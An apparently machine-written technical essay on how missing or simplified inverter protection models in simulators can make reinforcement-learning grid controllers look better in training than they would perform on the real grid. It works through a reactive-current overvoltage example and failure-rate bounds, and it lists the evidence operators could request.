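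Some studies simulate faults but include no inverters that can trip. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) tests battery controllers on a network with ten synchronous generators. Its faults last 0.15 to 0.25 seconds, several times longer than the three-cycle faults at Odessa. A longer fault is a harder test for the generators, but it can't show whether inverters would trip, because the simulator doesn't model those trips.

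### Slower tasks

Many learned controllers work on tasks in which the response to a fault hardly matters. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) controls capacitor banks and batteries on a 13-node local network over 24 operating intervals. The simulator calculates steady power flows and treats solar output as an input that varies through the day, so a wrong phase-jump threshold in the solar inverters would not change the policy's daily schedule. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* reports experiments on a model of the New England transmission grid. The performance bottlenecks it identifies concern grid operation rather than inverter protection.

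Simulators for slow tasks have errors too. *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon, 2025) reports that controllers trained in ideal smart-grid simulators fail on real networks because the simulators often neglect battery losses and sensor errors. A few days of ordinary data reveal neglected battery losses, because a battery loses energy every time it charges, while a trip missing from the simulator can go unnoticed for years.

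Other tasks depend only partly on the plants' dynamic models. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) describes a policy that keeps lines within their thermal limits and also moves the grid towards operating points where oscillations die away faster. Checking the thermal limits requires only a steady-state power flow calculation, but predicting how fast oscillations die away requires the dynamic models.

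Even a dispatch policy can depend on fault models indirectly, through the stability limits that operators derive from them. Suppose the true limit on a line is 900 MW, but a study whose models omit some plant trips sets it at 1,000 MW. An operator who usually runs the line at 850 MW would usually stay below the true limit without knowing it. A policy rewarded for using cheap power, like a conventional optimiser, would run the line close to 1,000 MW whenever that cut costs.

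### How model errors affect a trained policy

Of the three kinds of model error, parameter error is the easiest to deal with in training. Engineers can use domain randomisation, which *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers controllers for particle accelerators, describes as varying the simulator's parameters over a wide range during training. Instead of the best policy for one set of parameters $p$, the training program looks for

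$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D}\left[J(\pi, p)\right]$

where $D$ is the range of parameter values and the reward is averaged over it. A policy trained with recovery rates from 20% to 100% of output per second should cope with a plant that recovers at 40%. The range must include the real value, though, and NERC's 2024 survey suggests that designers should not centre a narrow range on the submitted models. It must also include the right modes. At Plant M, ride-through was off, and a designer who varied only the numbers within the ride-through mode would never have trained the policy on a plant like that.

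Simplifying the structure of a model can reverse the effect of an action. Suppose a policy learns to damp a 17 Hz oscillation, like the one in West Murray, in a simulator where its actions take effect immediately. If measurement, computing and communication take 29 milliseconds at the real plant, each correction arrives about half of the 59-millisecond cycle late and makes the oscillation larger. A designer who knows about the delay can add it to the simulator as a parameter and vary its length. Nadeem, Bahavarnia and Taha (2025), in *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems*, warn that a policy trained on a simplified model may be unstable on the detailed system. They therefore included the power electronics of wind and solar plants in their own simulations, but the tests they describe use sudden changes in demand, not short circuits.

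Randomisation cannot add logic that the simulator lacks. If the simulator has no trip function, the policy never encounters a trip in training and gets no reward for avoiding one.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics. The researchers built simulators by fitting neural networks to 10,000 rows of recordings of a walking robot, none of which included a fall. The simulators were accurate on recordings held back from the fitting. When the researchers trained walking policies in them, the single-network simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes run in physics instead of the fitted simulator. A grid model fitted to disturbances that a plant rode through also lacks data on failures, however closely it matches the recordings.

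Training can also remove or soften failures that the simulator does represent. In Nadeem and colleagues' study, if the simulation could not find a solution after an action, the program ended the episode and did not use it for training. This keeps meaningless numbers out of the training data, but the discarded actions may include the most dangerous ones. Yang and colleagues penalize excessive current in the reward. With their weights, a voltage error of 1 volt reduces the reward as much as letting the squared current exceed the squared limit by 100 A². If the limit were 20 A, running at 22.4 A would be penalized about as much as a 1 volt error. A real inverter might trip at that current and stay off for minutes.

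### Rewards that favour the model's mistakes

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) calls it "simulator exploitation" when training takes advantage of small errors in a model, so that a policy succeeds in simulation and fails in reality. An engineer who writes a control rule by hand tries a few settings, while a training program tries thousands of actions and keeps those that score best, including any that score well only because the simulator is wrong.

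Reactive support during a fault gives an illustrative example. Take the earlier case of a fault on one phase, which leaves an inverter with about 0.58 pu on two phases, 1.0 pu on the third and a positive-sequence voltage of 0.67 pu. The simulator contains only the positive-sequence voltage $V_1$. The reactance between the inverter and the rest of the grid is 0.4 pu, so a reactive current $I_q$ gives

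$V_1 = 0.67 + 0.4\,I_q$

If the reward is highest when the positive-sequence voltage $V_1$ is 1.0 pu, the best action is a reactive current of 0.83 pu. In the simulator, this current restores $V_1$ to 1.0 pu. In the real plant, the same balanced current also raises the third phase by 0.33 pu, to 1.33 pu. That is above the fixed 1.3 pu limit that tripped inverters at Odessa in 2021, so the inverter would shut down and $V_1$ would fall back to 0.67 pu.

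The conventional rule with a K-factor of 2 does worse in the simulator because it injects 0.37 pu of reactive current and leaves the positive-sequence voltage at about 0.81 pu. But the third phase reaches only 1.15 pu, so the real inverter stays connected, and a comparison in this simulator would rank the two controllers in the wrong order.

Varying the reactance in training would not help, because the policy would still aim for a positive-sequence voltage of 1.0 pu and push the third phase to 1.33 pu whenever it had enough current. An EMT simulator would show the high voltage on the third phase, but without the overvoltage trip, training would not penalise the policy for causing it. Training would favour more reactive current, the opposite of the K-factor repair after the first Odessa fault. If the designer added the trip and varied its threshold between 1.2 and 1.4 pu, the policy could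 learn to keep every phase below 1.2 pu.

Dann and colleagues propose fitting the simulator to the situations that matter most to a policy. They fit it against an adversary that searches for the policies the simulator predicts worst. In their control experiments, this reduced prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method can also be used to choose which data to collect next. For a grid controller, the most useful data would come from severe faults, which researchers can create in a laboratory but not on a transmission line.

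### What 10,000 successful simulations establish

The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 faults, chosen at random from the kinds of fault expected on the grid, and the controller handles all of them. If its true failure rate in the simulator were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

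$p \approx \dfrac{3}{n} = \dfrac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$

This bound applies to faults in the simulator. Now suppose that in a share $a$ of real faults, a trip acts that the simulator does not contain, and that the controller fails in a share $b$ of those. The failure rate on the real grid is

$p_{real} = (1 - a)\,p + ab$

With $a = 10\%$ and $b = 50\%$, the second term is 5%, and the first adds at most 0.03%. The real failure rate is then more than 160 times the bound from the simulations. Running a million simulations instead of 10,000 would lower the bound to 0.0003% but leave the real rate at about 5%.

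Nobody has measured $a$ or $b$ for a learned controller, and both may be much smaller. But even if the missing trip acted in only 1% of faults and made the controller fail in a tenth of those, the real failure rate would be about 0.1%, at least three times the bound.

Experience on the grid would reveal the problem slowly. A developer would need 59 severe faults in a row without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. Plants with the same inverters already trip together. If 50 such plants also used the same policy, they would probably fail together too, and one fault could expose the flaw at all of them.

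### Three replies from supporters of learned control

Conventional controls and planning studies depend on the same models, as supporters of learned controllers can point out. Chen, Haddadi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of IBR Control on the Performance of Under-Frequency Load Shedding Scheme*, study how inverter controls affect the conventional relays that disconnect customers when frequency falls. Engineers use simulations to help set those relays. It would be unfair to demand a perfect model for a learned controller and accept a poor one for a conventional controller.

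The reply supports equal scrutiny of both kinds of controller, but it does not establish that they are equally exposed to the simulator's mistakes. A K-factor rule has only one or two adjustable numbers, so tuning can do little to fit it to those mistakes, and an engineer can calculate what it will do at any voltage. A network with thousands of weights can fit them more closely. The advantage claimed for a learned controller is also usually a difference measured in simulation, and the overvoltage example shows how a missing trip can create such an advantage. The reply is stronger where developers tune conventional controls heavily in simulation, since that is also a search for whatever scores best.

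The term "model-free" can hide this dependence. Yang et al. and Nadeem et al. use the term because the learning algorithm does not need the system's equations. But in both studies the policy learned by acting in a simulator built from those equations, so errors in the equations still affect the policy.

Another reply is that learned methods can use field data, which include everything the real equipment does. There is evidence that controllers built from data can perform well. *A Data-Driven Optimal Control Architecture for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2025) found that its data-driven converter control stayed stable in a test with a voltage sag to 0.5 pu, while a conventional grid-following converter did not recover. *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware* (2025) describes a controller built from measurements on a pair of 3 kVA converters and run on a microcontroller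 that costs about $10.

The value of field data depends on what happened during the recording. In the 3 kVA experiment, the researchers collected data by adding random noise to the current commands while the other converter held the voltage at 1.0 pu and the frequency at 50 Hz. Such data describe small movements around normal operation and contain no voltage dip, angle jump or trip. Recordings from most working plants have the same limitation. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proposes using a simulator to learn how to explore, then collecting the decisive data on the real system, and demonstrates this on a robot. On a live grid, however, exploring the edge of a trip threshold would mean tripping a power plant.

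Pooling data strengthens this reply. A manufacturer with inverters at 100 plants could collect far more examples of severe faults than the owner of one plant, and the recorders that PRC-028-1 requires will save the waveforms. Laboratories can also safely apply severe faults to a single inverter. *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports transferring learned controls from simulation to a real-time test-bed, which is a step toward such tests. The data would still have to come from inverters with the same firmware and settings as those at the plant in question.

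The most persuasive reply is that fixed limits can bound the harm a policy does. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a safety shield enforces the limits when the policy runs, so the limits do not depend on what the policy learned. For the inverter in the overvoltage example, an engineer could let the policy move the reactive current at most 0.1 pu from the value the conventional rule sets. With a grid reactance of 0.4 pu, the policy could raise the voltage by at most 0.04 pu, and the third phase would stay below 1.2 pu whatever the policy's weights were.

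Limiting the controller this way would remove most of the apparent benefit, because the positive-sequence voltage would reach at most 0.85 pu, compared with 1.0 pu in the unrestricted simulation. The engineer also has to choose the right limits. A cap on the voltage of each phase protects against several overvoltage trips at once, even if nobody knows their exact thresholds, but it does not prevent a trip on dc bus unbalance. A limit learned from a model can be wrong in the same way as the policy, as Liu and colleagues' stable region can be when the grid changes. No limit on a controller's actions can prevent a trip that the fault itself causes.

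### Evidence to ask for

A buyer or grid operator could start with the plant's verified as-left settings and firmware version, and the developer should train and test the policy with them. A policy like the one Mukherjee and colleagues trained changes a control gain while the plant is running, so no single value of the gain describes the plant. The owner would have to submit the policy itself, with its weights and a version number, perhaps as a real-code model. Owners in Texas already have to ask ERCOT before changing field settings, and retraining such a policy should count as a change of settings.

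Playing back recorded events would test the simulator in which the policy learned, provided the events were severe enough to make plants trip and the developer had not used them for fitting. None of the Odessa phasor models that ERCOT tested would have passed. Playback is less useful for testing the policy, because it fixes the voltage at the recorded values. In the overvoltage example, the policy caused the high voltage, so playing back a recording of the same fault made with a conventional controller would not show it. To test the policy, engineers need a simulation in which the plant's current changes the voltage, or a hardware-in-the-loop test.

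Manufacturers could provide an attested list of the protective functions in their equipment without revealing their control code. A useful list would give, for each function, the quantity it measures, the length of the measurement window, the threshold, the delay, the time to restart, and whether the model includes it. The window matters because the 57 Hz setting at Blue Cut looked harmless without it. Such a list can be wrong, as the table of trip codes at Plant N/O was, so a laboratory should check a sample of the functions on a real inverter. If a manufacturer refuses to provide a list, the developer has no good reason to assume that the simulator includes every trip.

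The developer can then add the listed trips to the simulator and repeat the tests. The developer should test each trip both alone and with the others, since one trip can mask another, and should vary the thresholds, because installed settings often differ from documented ones. A few runs can be enough to reveal a failure. If a trip defeats the controller in half of the faults in which it acts, ten such simulated faults have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one failure.

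A manufacturer's list of the functions that can disconnect a plant will omit any it has forgotten and any in other companies' equipment. To account for these, engineers can disconnect plants during the simulated fault without modeling a cause, including all plants with the same inverter type at once. They should test the conventional controller under the same losses. A learned load-shedding policy that saves 26% when every plant rides through the fault might save less, or do worse than the existing rules, when 1,711 MW of solar output is lost.
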